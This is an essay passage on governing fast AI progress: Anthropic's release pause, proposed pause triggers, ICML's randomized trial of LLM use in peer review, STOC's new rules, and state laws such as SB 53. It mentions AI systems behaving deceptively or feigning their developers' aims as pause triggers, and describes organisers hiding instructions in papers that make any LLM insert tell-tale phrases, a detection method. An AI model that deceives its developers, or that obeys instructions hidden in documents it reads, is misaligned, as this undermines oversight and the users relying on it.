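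By the end of the month Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a commercial sacrifice, but a company that pauses general release can still train models and use them for its own research, which is what would speed up AI development. Anthropic had partly recognised this gap in October, when it acknowledged in its safety roadmap that rules about dangerous models might need to be supplemented with rules about the speed of research. It planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

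*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic criticism. It lists triggers for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that behaves deceptively or only pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that AI models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. The list is easier to write with hindsight, and no company had agreed to it. But people may well get used to each new capability and raise the threshold for a pause, and a company that writes its own triggers can do so without anyone else's consent.

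A conference could make the risk assessment compulsory only once a specified condition is met, though the November filing shows how much would depend on the wording. The rule would already apply if the condition were that a leading developer had determined that AI was doubling its pace of progress. Claude Mythos 5.2 would not have triggered the rule if tests of a released model had to show this doubling. The organisers would also need to name someone other than the developers to decide whether the condition had been met.

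### Trying a rule and publishing the results

Researchers who can't agree on whether a rule would work may agree to test it. The 2026 ICML conference did this in a dispute over whether reviewers should use large language models (LLMs). The organisers surveyed reviewers and wrote two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers.

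*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes the trial. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of papers. The organisers also applied it to a random 10% of the remaining 16,877 papers. The conference accepted 27.0% of these randomly chosen papers and 26.5% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Average scores were almost identical too. Reviews were about 7% longer where the organisers allowed LLMs.

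They also randomly assigned the policies to 1,920 reviewers who had no preference. When reviewers from both groups assessed the same paper, their scores differed on average by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.07. This shows that the ban made almost no difference to scores, but LLMs themselves may have made more. Detection software classed 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35% under the looser policy. If the ban changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, and affected scores in no other way, their scores could have shifted by as much as

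0.07 / 0.13 ≈ 0.5 points

and the average would still fall within the interval. The software can miss people who used an LLM only to understand a paper, so the ban may have changed more people's behaviour, in which case the possible effect on each is smaller.

The trial also tested enforcement. The organisers hid instructions in the papers for any LLM to include two particular phrases in its output. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and rejected 497 of their submissions. Yet in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, while the hidden phrases had appeared in only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. Many respondents blamed their workload or unclear limits. The study concludes that conferences may do better with guidance and incentives than with strict rules they can't enforce.

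The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a looser trial for 2027. Its organisers feared receiving too many papers whose authors had used AI and did not understand the results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports "intense debates", after which the 99-member committee voted for several rules at once and described them as experiments. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

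Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. The committee stressed that it would still mainly judge the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a submission solely because of a poor talk. That would be a serious penalty for a good researcher who explains things badly on camera. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to request exceptions.

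After about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without limits. The public list from STOC shows 1,665. Nobody can tell whether the five-paper limit lowered the number, because every author faced the same rules. The committee did not say in advance what result would make it keep or drop a rule. Decisions are due on 1 February 2027, so it still has time to choose how to judge the rules before it sees the outcome.

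The organisers of FOCS, STOC's sister conference, are consulting members before making any changes to its review process. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) follows a discussion at the 2026 meeting and invites comments until 4 January 2027. The organisers promise to publish a summary and stress that the survey is not a vote. A conference could also run a trial, then hold the discussion again once members have the trial's results.

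The risk-assessment rule could be tested with a design like ICML's. Suppose a conference expects 300 papers on automated AI research and requires the assessment from a random half. It could then count how many authors in each half describe a step they have already taken to reduce a risk. In 2021 Liu and colleagues found such a step in about 2% of the impact discussions they read. If the rate were 2% without the requirement and 10% with it, the difference would be 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13. That would be much better evidence than NeurIPS had in 2020, when it applied its requirement to everyone.

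Authors would probably accept the format, because some already write something similar. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires every 2027 submission to include a statement on how its authors used generative AI. But they only have to report what they did, whereas in a risk assessment they would also have to predict what others might do. In a one-year trial, organisers could measure what authors write and how long it takes them, but not whether the assessments prevent harm. If the rule expired unless the organisers renewed it, sceptics would have less reason to fear that a trial would become permanent by default.

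### Where a conference's power ends

No matter how a conference adopted this rule, it would apply only to people who want to publish there. The organisers could reject a paper that lacked a risk assessment, but they could not stop the company behind it from training the next model or using an unreleased one to do research. A company could also post its results on its own website, as Pachocki and Kaplan did with their figures on loss, or keep them secret.

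If the assessment is embarrassing or expensive, the companies with the most powerful systems have the most reason to stop submitting papers about them. University researchers, who need publications and have much less computing power, would then do most of the paperwork. A short factual section would reduce this danger, but readers would also learn less about the systems that matter most.

ICML could not see most of what reviewers did on their computers, even in its own review process. It has no inspectors and could not look inside a company's data centre.

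### What binds the companies

California, New York and Illinois have begun to require some measures that a conference can't impose. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July) explains what Illinois added. Anthropic (*An update on independent evaluators*) and OpenAI (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*) have also given outside assessors regular access.

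| Arrangement | What it requires or allows | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
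| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to the other two laws, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports | Announced in October 2026 |
| OpenAI and four assessors | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work within agreed limits and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Announced in November 2026 |

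The state laws bind companies without their consent, but they mostly deal with disclosure. SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before it trains a model, but California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

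SB 53 also covers the use of unreleased models, which no conference can regulate. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, so outside researchers can't check them.

The assessors may learn much more than a state official who reads a summary, and may learn it earlier. But they depend on voluntary agreements with only two developers. The Illinois audits could close part of this gap, since a developer will not be able to decline them. How much the audits achieve will depend on how independent the auditors are and what they can see, and nobody will know that before 2028.

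### Whether community norms influenced the laws

Company policies had the clearest influence. In 2024 Karnofsky expected voluntary if-then commitments to spread, outside auditors to start checking them, and governments to write regulations based on those that had worked, perhaps in about two years. This partly happened. Companies published safety frameworks, and California then required large developers to publish one and follow it. The state acted before a mature system of auditors existed, and it let the companies choose most of their own triggers.

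Academic researchers also influenced SB 53 by advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who asked a group of experts for advice after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Their June 2025 report, with Bommasani among its lead writers, supported transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and legislators drew on it for SB 53. Researchers can therefore affect a law without consensus across their field, although in this case the governor chose the experts.

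There is no comparable evidence that conference rules such as impact statements and ethics review shaped any of the three laws. Defenders of community norms can answer that the effects are indirect. Companies hire from the research community, and someone who has learned to ask about risks in every paper may ask the same questions at work. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement on pacing. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, and Anthropic's own policy prohibits retaliation against staff who report that it has broken its safety rules. A norm can make people more likely to use these protections because it gives them a shared idea of what counts as a breach.

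Norms can also gain legal force when a law refers to good practice, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring evaluations to reflect the "state of the art". American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence, though not proof, of what reasonable care requires. If most researchers published risk assessments for automated AI research, a company that made none would find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have expected it to.

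This defence is plausible but weakest where speed matters. A norm can take years to influence hiring, technical standards and court decisions, while Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress soon. A company can also hire people who don't share the norm, and a researcher who objects may have to choose between staying silent and losing their job.

The proposed rule could still be useful to people with more power than a conference. Organisers could test a short assessment form on published papers, find out which questions get informative answers, and release the form with the results. California officials could then suggest it for the summaries on internal use, and the Illinois auditors could adapt it before they start work in 2028. Companies would answer the same questions about systems they had never described in a paper.
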